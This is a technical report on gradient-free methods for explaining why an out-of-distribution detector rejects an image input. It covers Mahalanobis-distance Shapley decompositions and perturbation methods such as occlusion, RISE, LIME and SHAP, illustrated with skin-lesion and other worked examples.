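# Explaining why an out-of-distribution input is rejected, without gradients

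## What it means to reject an input and to explain the rejection

An image classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned in training, even an input that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection guards against this by computing a single score for each input that measures how much it differs from the training data. If the score is too high, the system rejects the input by withholding its prediction. Because the score alone doesn't tell the user why the input was rejected, explanation methods try to show the reason, usually by marking the parts of the input responsible.

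For example, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. They sorted the public ISIC collection by hand so that the 25,266 training images contained no ink, rulers or colour charts, and set aside 2,358 photographs with ink on the skin as inputs that a detector ought to reject. Classification accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 on images with black ink.

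If the system rejects one of these photographs without explanation, a dermatologist cannot tell whether to clean the skin and retake the picture, or whether the lesion is of a kind the classifier never learned. A useful explanation would point to the ink and show that the system would have accepted the same photograph without it. A heatmap over the lesion would not explain the rejection, even if it correctly showed what led the classifier to the label "benign".

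### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data because it belongs to an unknown class or has an unfamiliar appearance. Both terms are relative to a particular training set. For example, clinicians draw on skin to mark the site of a biopsy. *Global Saliency* (2019) uses 12,563 clinical photographs, in which ink appears on 48% of the ordinary moles and 76% of the actinic keratoses, which are rough, sun-damaged patches. For a classifier trained on these photographs, ink is not unusual. An explanation that attributes a rejection to ink is therefore a claim about the training images as well as the rejected photograph.

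*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect, from near OOD inputs, which lie close to the edge of the training data and which detectors easily confuse with ID inputs. Training data can also have gaps. If the training set of a cat-and-dog classifier lacks a certain dog breed, images of that breed are OOD even though they show dogs.

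The literature separates two kinds of departure from the training data. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. In covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while the relation between image and label, p(y|x), stays the same, as when familiar objects appear at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as typical covariates.

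The same ink mark can be either covariate shift or semantic shift. Ink on skin is covariate shift because the lesion is still malignant or benign. Anthony and colleagues also tested ink on metal nuts and pills, where they count it as semantic shift because those classifiers sort items by defect and ink is not one of their defect classes.

An explanation can point to ink on skin, an artifact that the training data lacked, but with an unknown disease there may be nothing to mark except the whole lesion. The rejection itself does not show which of the two has happened. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors meant for unknown classes rely heavily on changed appearance in practice, so they can easily reject a known class in an unfamiliar style.

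### From input to refusal

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes most modern detectors as compressing all the evidence about an input into a single number and comparing it with a cut-off. In this report, the number is the rejection score s(x), where higher always means more OOD, and the cut-off is the threshold τ. The system rejects x when s(x) > τ. In many papers, including the one by Anthony and colleagues, lower scores mean more OOD, so it helps to check the direction of the score before interpreting the sign of any explanation.

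One family of detectors reads the classifier's outputs. The last layer produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. The maximum softmax probability detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of OOD, so that 1 minus the largest probability serves as the rejection score. The energy detector uses the logits directly:

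E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Weak logits give a higher energy, hence a higher rejection score. Three invented pairs of logits show how the two scores differ.

| Logits (benign, malignant) | Largest probability | 1 − largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −6.01 |
| 6, 5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −6.31 |
| 2, 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −2.31 |

The softmax score depends only on the gap between the logits, so it cannot separate the last two rows. The energy score separates them because it responds to the logits' overall level. An explanation of one score therefore doesn't explain the other, even for the same network and image.

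The other large family of detectors uses the activations of an internal layer. The average activation pattern of a class's training examples is the class centroid, and the rejection score is the distance from the input's pattern to the nearest centroid. Detectors measure this distance in different ways; the Mahalanobis score, for example, gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot. Some detectors use the input's nearest neighbours among stored training examples instead of centroids.

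The threshold usually comes from ID data alone. *CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, measures how well the main directions of variation in its training features can reproduce a new image's features, with 1 as a perfect fit. Its threshold is the 5th percentile of that fit on held-out ID images, 0.9426. If the score is instead 1 minus the fit, the threshold is 0.0574, and about 5% of ID images score above it. Such a threshold would reject about 316 of the 6,316 clean test photographs in the ISIC experiment, and an attribution method would produce a heatmap for each of them, even though they contain nothing foreign.

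Two figures summarise how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs. AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random OOD input as more OOD than a random ID input, with 50% as chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different FPR95s. Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, tested detectors on endoscopy images, with three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract as ID and five other classes as OOD. On a ResNet-18 network, maximum softmax probability and their own score had nearly equal AUROCs, 90.3% and 90.76%, but the FPR95 was 41.72% for maximum softmax probability and 28.84% for theirs. Neither figure measures whether a detector responds to the right part of the image, and on the ISIC photographs detection depends on the colour of the ink.

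### Three questions about one rejected photograph

An attribution assigns each input feature or region a number that measures how much it contributed to a chosen output. The choice of output determines which question the attribution answers, and someone who asks why the system rejected a photograph may mean any of three questions.

*Why did the model predict this class?* Here the chosen output is the logit for "benign". Most heatmaps for image classifiers answer this question. The answer may be correct but unrelated to the rejection, since the detector may use different information.

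*Why is the rejection score high?* The chosen output is now the score s(x). In an invented example, a detector computes its score by adding up contributions from regions of the input. The lesion contributes 7, the surrounding skin 2 and the ink 3, for a total of 12, which is above the threshold of 10. The lesion contributes the most to the high score.

*Why did the score cross the threshold?* Suppose that in accepted photographs the lesion also contributes about 7 and the skin about 2, so a score of about 9 is normal for a photograph of a lesion. The ink then explains the crossing, because without it the score would be 9 and the system would accept the image. If a ruler in the same picture added another 3, the total would be 15, and removing either the ink or the ruler alone would leave 12, still above the threshold. The explanation would then have to include both.

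*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), a paper on inspecting manufactured goods, builds this comparison into the explanation. It rescales each component score ŝ so that 1 marks the limit of normal, and attributes the detection using only the excess, max(ŝ − 1, 0). A component within its normal range therefore contributes nothing, however large its raw score. For a fault of composition, the output can be as simple as "label: 0 vs. 2", meaning that the product has no label while normal products have two.

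An input can also be rejected either because it lies between classes or because it lies far from all of them. For example, an internal layer might have only two dimensions, with the "benign" centroid at (0, 0), the "malignant" centroid at (10, 0), and a classifier that divides them halfway. An input at (5, 0) has softmax probabilities of 50% for each class, so an output-based detector rejects it. A distance detector with a threshold of 6 accepts it, since it is only 5 away from either centroid. An input at (−30, 0) is 30 away from the nearest centroid, so the distance detector rejects it. The output-based detector accepts it, because it lies so far on the benign side that its softmax probability for "benign" is close to 100%.

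These cases need different explanations. For the input between two classes, the explanation should show which features favour "benign" and which favour "malignant"; the image may contain nothing unusual. For the distant input, it should show what makes the image unlike both classes. Real OOD inputs include both kinds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) bases a detector on the observation that OOD inputs can lie closer to the decision boundaries than ID inputs do, whereas Anthony and colleagues cite experiments in which artifacts led to predictions as confident as those on clean images.

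*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) concludes that such detectors establish whether the internal features are atypical or the prediction is unconfident, neither of which shows that the input came from a different distribution. The objection seems right, and it limits what an explanation of a rejection score can show. For example, a classifier can give a 50–50 prediction for an ordinary mole that is hard to classify. If the detector rejects the image for that reason, a faithful explanation would describe an ambiguous lesion, and it would be a mistake to present that as evidence that the image came from a different distribution.

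### What "gradient-free" covers

A gradient-free explanation is produced without using derivatives of the model, though the model itself may have been trained with them. The term covers three quite different procedures, and the suitable one depends mostly on what the person explaining the rejection can access.

The least demanding approach is to query the system as a black box, by changing part of the image, resubmitting it, and recording how the rejection score changes. This is the only option when a supplier offers the classifier as a service and keeps its internals private. It requires the supplier to return the score. If the system returns only "accepted" or "rejected", a change that moves the score from 15 to 12 against a threshold of 10 can't be detected.

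When a network's internals are accessible, one can instead compute an explanation from its activations and weights. Chhetri and colleagues divide each output of the last layer among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight. This approach matters most for spiking neural networks, whose neurons emit a pulse, or 1, when their internal potential exceeds a limit and a 0 otherwise. The derivative of that step is zero everywhere except at the limit, where it is undefined, so it provides little information for the usual gradient heatmaps. In *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) devised an attribution method for these networks that marks the features pushing an input away from a chosen class. These include artifacts and missing regions, which are parts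 that accepted inputs of the class have but this one lacks. They trained the networks with surrogate gradients, which come from a smooth approximation of the step, but the explanation needs no derivatives.

The third procedure compares the input with reference examples, such as the closest accepted photograph. It suits detectors that work by comparison or by rules. A tree-based detector sends the input through a series of yes-or-no splits, so its score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. A nearest-neighbour detector's score usually has a gradient, but a clinician can look directly at the stored examples that determined the score.

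### What happens to gradient maps on OOD images

The standard way to explain an image classifier's output uses gradients. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known gradient-based method, calculates how much a small change in each internal feature map would alter the predicted class's logit, averages those derivatives into one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps to form a heatmap. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that such explanations break down on OOD images. The heatmap settled on the object in an image of a known ImageNet class, but it was meaningless for an iNaturalist image of a class outside the training labels. *GAIA* attributes this to two irregularities in the derivatives: their averages contained more extreme values, and far fewer individual derivatives were exactly zero. A feature whose derivative is zero throughout receives no importance, so when the zeros disappear,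 nearly every feature receives some.

Chen and colleagues used this disorder to detect OOD inputs. Their GAIA-Z method counts the non-zero derivatives, while GAIA-A uses the averages. With CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, as ID data and a ResNet34 network, GAIA-Z had an average FPR95 of 3.26%, compared with 28.96% for the Mahalanobis score, 39.79% for energy and 50.58% for maximum softmax probability. They also reported weaker results on vision transformers, for which gradient attribution is harder.

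Later tests have made the finding look much less general. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran GAIA-A on two ImageNet classifiers of similar design and accuracy. Its average AUROC was 87.85% on the classifier trained directly on ImageNet, but 47.42%, slightly below chance, on the one pretrained on a larger collection and then fine-tuned. Most of the other detectors also did worse on the pretrained model, but maximum softmax probability lost only about 10 points, compared with about 40 for GAIA-A, and the Mahalanobis score gained about 31. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities on which detectors like GAIA depend. If so, the absence of irregularities in a pretrained model's gradient map is no evidence that the input is in-distribution.

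Others have kept the gradients and tried to use them better. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses them to find the internal features behind false confidence on OOD inputs and suppresses those features while the model runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) perturbs the gradients to estimate uncertainty, and reports more compact and stable explanations for both ID and OOD images.

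Some of the disorder also appears in explanations computed without derivatives. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) explains a prediction by a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, provably prevent small changes to the other pixels from altering it. The size of that set separated handwritten digits from OOD photographs and traffic signs better than maximum softmax probability did. Chhetri and colleagues, whose relevance formula contains no derivative, also found fainter and more diffuse maps on OOD endoscopy images than on ID ones. Like Grad-CAM, both methods explain the class prediction, which has no sound basis when an input belongs to no known class. Removing the gradient does not change this, so an explanation of the rejection has to explain the rejection score instead.

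## Splitting the distance to each class into contributions from features

A rejection score is easiest to explain when it is already a sum, because each term can then count as the contribution of one feature. The squared distance between an input and a class centroid has this form:

d²_c(x) = Σₖ (xₖ − μ_ck)²

Here xₖ is the input's k-th feature, meaning the activation of the k-th unit in the layer the detector reads, and μ_ck is the value of that feature in the centroid of class c. The simplest distance detector uses the smallest of these distances as its rejection score, s(x) = min_c d²_c(x).

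### Features that push an input away from every class

A feature that separates the input from one class but not from another does not explain a rejection, since the input has to be far from all the centroids. To find the features that do, compute each feature's contribution to each class distance and take the smallest:

mₖ = min_c (xₖ − μ_ck)²

If mₖ is large, the input's value of feature k is far from every class's typical value. In an example with three classes, the centroids are A (0, 0, 0), B (4, 0, 0) and C (0, 4, 0), the input is at (1, 1, 5) and the threshold is 9.

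| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 | 1 | 25 | 27 |
| Class B | 9 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| Class C | 1 | 9 | 25 | 35 |
| Smallest contribution | 1 | 1 | 25 | |

The score is 27, so the detector rejects the input. Feature 3 adds 25 to every distance, while features 1 and 2 mainly separate the classes from one another. Setting feature 3 to 0, the value all three classes share, reduces the squared distance to A to 2, and the detector accepts the input. Moving features 1 and 2 onto A's centroid instead leaves a squared distance of 25, and the detector still rejects it. Feature 3 therefore explains the rejection, but feature 1 explains why the input looks more like A than like B, because it accounts for the entire gap of 8 between those two squared distances.

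*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) provides some evidence that real OOD inputs behave like this one. Using ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kim and Yoon measured a weighted distance from each test image to every class centroid and sorted the distances. On average, ID images had one small distance followed by a sharp rise to a plateau, whereas OOD images were comparatively far from all the classes. A particular rejected image may look different. Kim and Yoon also add the variance of the distances across classes to their detector's score, so an explanation of that score would have to cover this term too. In the example above, feature 3 has no effect on the variance because it raises all three distances equally.

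The definition can miss an unusual combination of features, such as a photograph of an animal with the head of one known species and the body of another. An input at (4, 4, 0) has squared distances of 32, 16 and 16, so the detector rejects it. But feature 1 matches class B exactly and feature 2 matches class C exactly, so the smallest contribution of every feature is 0. The sum of the smallest contributions is always less than or equal to the score, and any shortfall comes from features that match different classes. An explanation should report that shortfall as well as the individual features.

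### The Mahalanobis distance

The plain distance treats a deviation of 2 the same way in a feature that routinely varies by 10 and in one that hardly varies at all. It also ignores correlation. If two features normally rise and fall together, an input in which one rises and the other falls is suspicious even when neither value is extreme. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both:

d²_c(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

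The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The entries ω_jk of its inverse are the weights in the distance formula. If every feature has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0, Σ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the squared Euclidean distance.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) turned this distance into a rejection score for neural networks. The method computes the mean activations of each class and a single covariance matrix from the training images' deviations from their own class means. Sharing one covariance matrix makes the score easier to explain. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out, a detector with a separate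 matrix for each class has to compare full likelihoods. These include a term for the overall spread of each class, and that term can't be attributed to any feature of the input.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data, the basic score of Lee and colleagues had an FPR95 of 45.49%, compared with 67.53% for maximum softmax probability. Two additions to the basic score lowered its FPR95 to 3.58%, and both affect the explanation. The first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. Finding that direction takes a derivative, so reproducing the score requires gradients even if the split itself does not. The second combines distances from several layers in a weighted sum. Each layer can have a different nearest class, so one has to split each layer's distance separately and multiply the parts by that layer's weight.

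### Dividing the distance among correlated features

Let dₖ = xₖ − μₖ be the deviation of feature k from one centroid. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of dⱼ dₖ ω_jk over all pairs of features. A term with j = k belongs to one feature, but a term with j ≠ k belongs to two, so we need a rule for dividing it between them.

The Shapley value is such a rule. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the earnings when they join the group, averaged over all possible orders of joining. *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) applies the rule to the squared distance of an observation from the mean of a population. Features that have not yet joined are set to their mean values, so the distance starts at 0 and ends at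 its full size.

Suppose feature k joins when the features in a set S are already there. The squared distance then rises by

dₖ² ω_kk + 2 dₖ Σ_{j in S} ω_kj dⱼ

In a random order, any other feature j comes before k exactly half the time. Averaging therefore turns the factor of 2 into 1 and extends the sum to all the other features, which gives the closed form:

φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) Σⱼ ω_kj (xⱼ − μⱼ)

So each of the two features in a cross term gets half of it. Summing φₖ over all features restores the original double sum, and the shares therefore add up exactly to the squared distance.

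For most models, computing the Shapley value exactly requires an output for every subset of features, so people estimate it by querying the model on a sample of subsets. Here the detector already computes Σ⁻¹(x − μ) to get the distance, and multiplying that vector element by element with x − μ gives every feature's share. With 512 features, the whole calculation takes about 262,000 multiplications per class, while using the definition directly would require computing 2⁵¹² distances.

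Mayrhofer and Filzmoser note that the Shapley value is the only division with all three of its defining properties: the shares add up to the whole, two features that always add the same amount receive equal shares, and a feature that adds at least as much in one setting as in another receives at least as large a share in the first. But the shares are unique only for a given way of removing features. An alternative is to replace each absent feature with its expected value given the features present. That changes the shares, requires assumptions about the distribution, and may make the computation time exponential again.

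Mayrhofer and Filzmoser compute φₖ for a single mean. To extend this to a classifier, which has one centroid per class, we compute φₖ for each centroid and again take the smallest value for each feature. When Σ is the identity, φₖ is (xₖ − μₖ)², so the contributions in the three-class table were already Shapley values.

### What a negative share means

Consider two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The inverse covariance matrix then has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere.

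| Deviations from the centroid | Squared distance | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.44 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| (2, −2) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| (3, 1) | 14.44 | 18.33 | −3.89 |

The plain squared distance is 8 in both of the first two rows. The Mahalanobis distance is nine times as large in the second row because features that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions.

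In the last row, feature 2 has a negative share. If feature 1 keeps its deviation of 3, resetting feature 2 to its mean raises the squared distance by 10.56, from 14.44 to 25. If feature 1 is already at its mean, the same reset lowers the squared distance by 2.78. Feature 2's share is the average of what its value adds in these two cases, (−10.56 + 2.78)/2 = −3.89. A negative share means that, on average, the feature's value makes the input less unusual than its mean would, because the value partly fits the other features' deviations.

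A feature with a negative share can still be abnormal. With feature 1 at 3, feature 2 is expected to deviate from its mean by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, but it deviates by only 1. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser flag an observation when its squared distance exceeds the 99th percentile for normally distributed data, which is 9.21 for two features. Raising feature 2 to 2.4 lowers the squared distance to 9, so moving only the feature with the negative share further from its mean would get the input accepted. A heatmap that drops negative values or colours them as "normal" would hide this.

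Splitting the distance by pairs of features makes such cases easier to interpret. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser define the interaction between features j and k as 2 dⱼ dₖ ω_jk, and prove that interactions among three or more features are zero. For deviations of (2, −2) the interaction is +17.78, and for (2, 2) it is −17.78. The sign shows whether the two features conflict or agree. The equal shares in the first two rows of the table do not show this.

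### Other ways to split the same distance

Garthwaite and Koch (2016), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Individual Variables to a Quadratic Form*, proposed a rival division. They transform the features into uncorrelated ones that stay as closely correlated with the originals as possible, and square the results. One can also split the distance along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the independent directions in which the training data vary. In the two-feature case, these are the features' common level, with variance 1.8, and the difference between them, with variance 0.2. All three methods divide the same 14.44 for the input with deviations (3, 1):

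| Method | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Feature 1: 18.33 | Feature 2: −3.89 |
| Garthwaite and Koch | Feature 1: 13.89 | Feature 2: 0.56 |
| Eigenvectors | Common level: 4.44 | Difference: 10.00 |

The Garthwaite–Koch parts can't be negative, which makes them easier to display, but they hide that resetting feature 2 to its mean would increase the distance. The eigenvector split is arguably the clearest here, since it attributes most of the distance to the disagreement between the features. In a real network, though, each eigenvector mixes hundreds of units. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that one can write the same Mahalanobis distance as a sum over many different sets of directions, of which the eigenvectors are only one, so anyone presenting a split should say which one it is.

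*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) uses the eigenvector split to study which directions detect OOD images. It recomputes the FPR95 of several large pretrained networks with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some networks needed only a few directions and others needed most of them, while a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions. The Mahalanobis distance gives a large weight to a direction in which training images hardly differ, so that direction can dominate a rejection even if it corresponds to nothing a person would notice in the picture.

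### Do the shares find the features that someone changed?

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser built two search procedures on the closed form. The Shapley Cell Detector (SCD) takes the feature with the largest share, moves it towards its mean, recomputes the shares, and repeats this until the observation is no longer an outlier. The Multivariate Outlier Explainer (MOE) is similar but moves features towards the values expected given the observation's unflagged features.

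SCD and MOE can disagree completely. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's example has five features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlations of 0.9, and an observation at (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). Its squared distance is 44.90, against a limit of 15.09, and the features' shares of that distance are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84. SCD resets features 5, 4 and 3 to their means, which lowers the squared distance to 8.04. MOE flags features 1 and 2, and moving both to about 2.19 lowers it to 6.6. Either repair would get the observation accepted. SCD treats three features as too high for the population as a whole, while MOE treats two as too low given the other three. The observation alone doesn't show which features are wrong, so an explanation should include both repairs.

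To test the procedures' accuracy, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser altered known values in simulated, normally distributed data with 5 to 40 features. "Shifted" values were all moved together by a set amount, while "structured" values formed unusual combinations although each looked fairly ordinary alone. They compared the procedures with cellHandler, a method designed to find individual outlying values. The F-score combines precision, the share of flagged values that had been altered, with recall, the share of altered values that were flagged.

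| Correlations | Alteration | SCD | MOE | cellHandler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, some very high | Shifted | 0.708 | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Mixed, some very high | Structured | 0.540 | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| Low | Shifted | 0.574 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
| Low | Structured | 0.729 | 0.695 | 0.722 |
| Moderate | Shifted | 0.507 | 0.528 | 0.522 |
| Moderate | Structured | 0.627 | 0.599 | 0.634 |

No method performs best in every condition. The most worrying result for someone explaining a rejection is SCD's precision of only 0.546 on structured alterations with mixed correlations, which means that nearly half of the values it flagged had not been altered. MOE's precision there was 0.916, with almost the same recall (0.545 against SCD's 0.551). Activations in a network are often strongly correlated, so this is probably the more relevant condition, and it favours comparing a feature with its context rather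 than with its mean.

On real data, the shares mostly had a recognisable explanation. Among 245 cars reviewed by the television programme *Top Gear*, fuel consumption explained why the three most unusual models, all hybrids, stood out. For the SsangYong Rodius, the main contribution came from an acceleration figure of 0, an error in the published dataset. MOE also picked out the weight of the Pagani Huayra, which is unexpectedly light for such an expensive car at 1,350 kg, but not that of the 1,990 kg Bugatti Veyron. These cases show that the shares can be informative, but they are weaker evidence than the simulations because the right answers were not set in advance.

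### From tables to video frames and curves

The closed form also works directly on pixels if the detector measures its distance there. Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser (2024), in *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data*, treat a greyscale image as a matrix and assume that its covariance separates into one matrix for rows and one for columns. The shares of all pixels are then

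Φ(X) = (X − M) ∘ Ω_row (X − M) Ω_col

where M is the mean image, Ω_row and Ω_col are the inverse covariance matrices, and ∘ multiplies element by element. The assumption makes estimation feasible. A frame of 128 × 160 pixels has 20,480 values, and estimating their full covariance would take more than 20,480 frames. The separated version has a unique estimate from as few as four, although a reliable one needs more.

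They tested the method on 633 frames of a beach surveillance video in which a man walks into view near frame 500. The largest shares fell on his outline and most of his head, and the distance dropped briefly while he was behind a tree. The distance also rose between frames 400 and 450, when nobody was there. The shares traced the outline of the palm tree, which Mayrhofer and colleagues attributed to wind or a slight camera movement. This helps explain a rise that would otherwise look like a false alarm. The method needs a fixed camera, because the mean image is meaningful only if each pixel shows the same part of the scene in every frame. Rows or columns that never change also make the covariance matrix impossible to invert without adding a correction.

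*Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues, 2026) extends the split to sets of curves, so that each share belongs to one curve during one interval of time. The paper applies this to 75 years of sea temperatures in four regions of the Pacific. For the strong El Niño of 2015–16, the largest shares came from the central region, Niño 3.4, in autumn and winter, which agrees with the usual pattern of warming.

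Mayrhofer and colleagues also tested localisation more directly in simulations, adding short waves to between one and nine of ten curves and checking whether the shares ranked the altered parts highest. The shares identified the altered curves better than the competing methods did, and using an estimated covariance matrix instead of the true one reduced accuracy only slightly. Locating the waves in time was harder. With the time axis cut into 5 or 10 intervals, the shares generally did better than the alternatives, but with 100 intervals no method did particularly well, and the shares were level with the others or slightly behind. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that neighbouring intervals are correlated, so the contribution of a local disturbance spreads into the intervals around it. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated, so in images the total for a region is likely to be more trustworthy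 than the exact pixel with the highest value.

### Where the split can mislead

A split describes the distance to one centroid, and a repair can change which centroid is nearest. With the earlier three classes and threshold 9, an input at (8, 5, 0) has squared distances of 89 to A, 41 to B and 65 to C. For the nearest class, B, feature 1 contributes 16 and feature 2 contributes 25, which suggests repairing feature 2. But setting feature 2 to B's value leaves 16, and the detector still rejects the input. Setting feature 1 to 0 instead leaves a squared distance of 1 to C, and the detector accepts the input. Each feature's smallest contribution across the classes is 16 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and the larger value correctly identifies feature 1 in this case. These minimums don't predict the new score, though, so any repair requires recomputing the distance to every class.

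Strong correlation between features also makes the shares unstable. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) points out that when a network packs each class tightly around its centroid, the covariance matrix becomes nearly impossible to invert and the distance becomes highly sensitive to small deviations. Take two features with variance 1, correlation 0.99 and deviations of 1 and 0.5, so that neither is far from its mean. The squared distance is 13.07, above the limit of 9.21, and the shares are 25.38 and −12.31. If the estimated correlation were 0.98 instead, the shares would roughly halve, to 12.88 and −6.06, and the squared distance would fall to 6.82, so the input would be accepted.

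Garthwaite and Koch likewise warn that individual contributions become less clear-cut when variables are nearly redundant. They recommend combining such variables into new ones, and they show how to obtain confidence intervals by bootstrapping (repeating the calculation on resampled data). A simple alternative to combining the variables is to add up the Shapley shares of a correlated group. In the example with correlation 0.99, the total is 13.07, and reporting it avoids the two large numbers that nearly cancel. The total still depends on the estimated correlation, so grouping doesn't replace the confidence intervals.

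Many current detectors also modify the distance. Mahalanobis++, described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), first rescales each input's activations to a total length of 1. Activations of (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8), but if the 4 is reset to 0 before rescaling, they become (1, 0), so changing one feature also changes the other. The closed form is still exact for the rescaled features, but any repair must be made before rescaling and the score then recomputed. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the mean of all the training data, measured with its own covariance matrix. One can split both distances by feature and subtract the shares. Janiak and colleagues found that this version detected OOD images better in most settings, especially with networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet. A feature can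 have a large share of the ordinary distance but a small share of the relative one, and only the relative share explains the decision of a detector that uses the relative distance.

Finally, the features in most of these detectors are hidden units, not parts of the picture. If unit 212 accounts for most of the distance to every class, a dermatologist still doesn't know whether to look at the ink, the lesion or the lighting, because a single unit can respond to several patterns in different places. This problem didn't arise with the beach video because distance was measured on the pixels. For a detector that uses a hidden layer, one has to carry each unit's contribution back through the network to show which parts of the image it came from.

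## Changing parts of the input and watching the rejection score

Changing the picture avoids the problem of hidden units. If removing the ink from a photograph lowers the rejection score, the ink contributed to the rejection, whatever the detector computes internally. These black-box methods need only the detector's outputs.

### The procedure and its four common forms

All these methods follow the same steps:

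1. Divide the input into regions. For an image, these can be the squares of a grid or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. For a table of measurements, each column can be a region.
2. Choose the output to explain: the rejection score s(x), or the decision, coded as 1 for rejected and 0 for accepted.
3. Make copies of the input in which some regions have a replacement, such as plain grey.
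4. Submit every copy to the detector and record the output.
5. Combine the outputs into one number for each region.

Explanation software usually takes a function that returns class probabilities, so by default it explains the label. To explain a rejection, the function has to return the rejection score or the accept-or-reject decision instead.

Occlusion replaces one region at a time. With n regions it takes n + 1 queries, and the attribution of region k is

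aₖ = s(x) − s(x with region k replaced)

In the earlier photograph, the lesion adds 7 to the score, the skin 2 and the ink 3, and the threshold is 10. Replacing the ink lowers the score from 12 to 9, so the ink's attribution is 3 and the system accepts the edited copy. Replacing the lesion lowers the score to 5, and the system accepts that copy too. The lesion adds about as much in accepted photographs, so it helps to run the same occlusion on a few of those for comparison.

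RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many parts of the image at once with random masks. As *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes it, each mask Mᵢ sets some pixels to 0, and a pixel's importance is a weighted sum of the outputs for the masked images. Dividing by the number of masks that leave the pixel p visible turns the sum into an average:

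R(p) = Σᵢ s(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p) / Σᵢ Mᵢ(p)

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. N masks take N queries, however many regions there are.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear model to the detector's answers. Let zᵢₖ be 1 if region k is intact in copy i and 0 if it has a replacement. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ (s(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σₖ βₖ zᵢₖ)²

and βₖ is the attribution of region k. The weight wᵢ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. N copies take N queries. A unique solution needs at least n + 1 of them, and a stable one usually needs many more.

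Sampled SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates the Shapley value of each region. It starts with every region replaced, restores the regions one by one in a random order, and records how much the score changes each time. Averaging over m random orders gives

φₖ = (1/m) Σᵣ [s(just after restoring k in order r) − s(just before)]

Every order begins and ends with the same two images, so m orders of n regions take m(n − 1) + 2 queries. With 50 regions and 20 orders, this is 982 queries, compared with 51 for occlusion.

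### What changes when the target is the rejection score

Hiding much of a picture usually lowers the probability of the predicted class. It often raises the rejection score, because few training photographs have large grey areas. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies occlusion, RISE and LIME to account for masked images being OOD themselves, and reports that the modified methods perform as well as or better than the originals. The 2021 paper explains class predictions, but the problem is more direct for a rejection score because making the image more OOD directly changes the score being explained.

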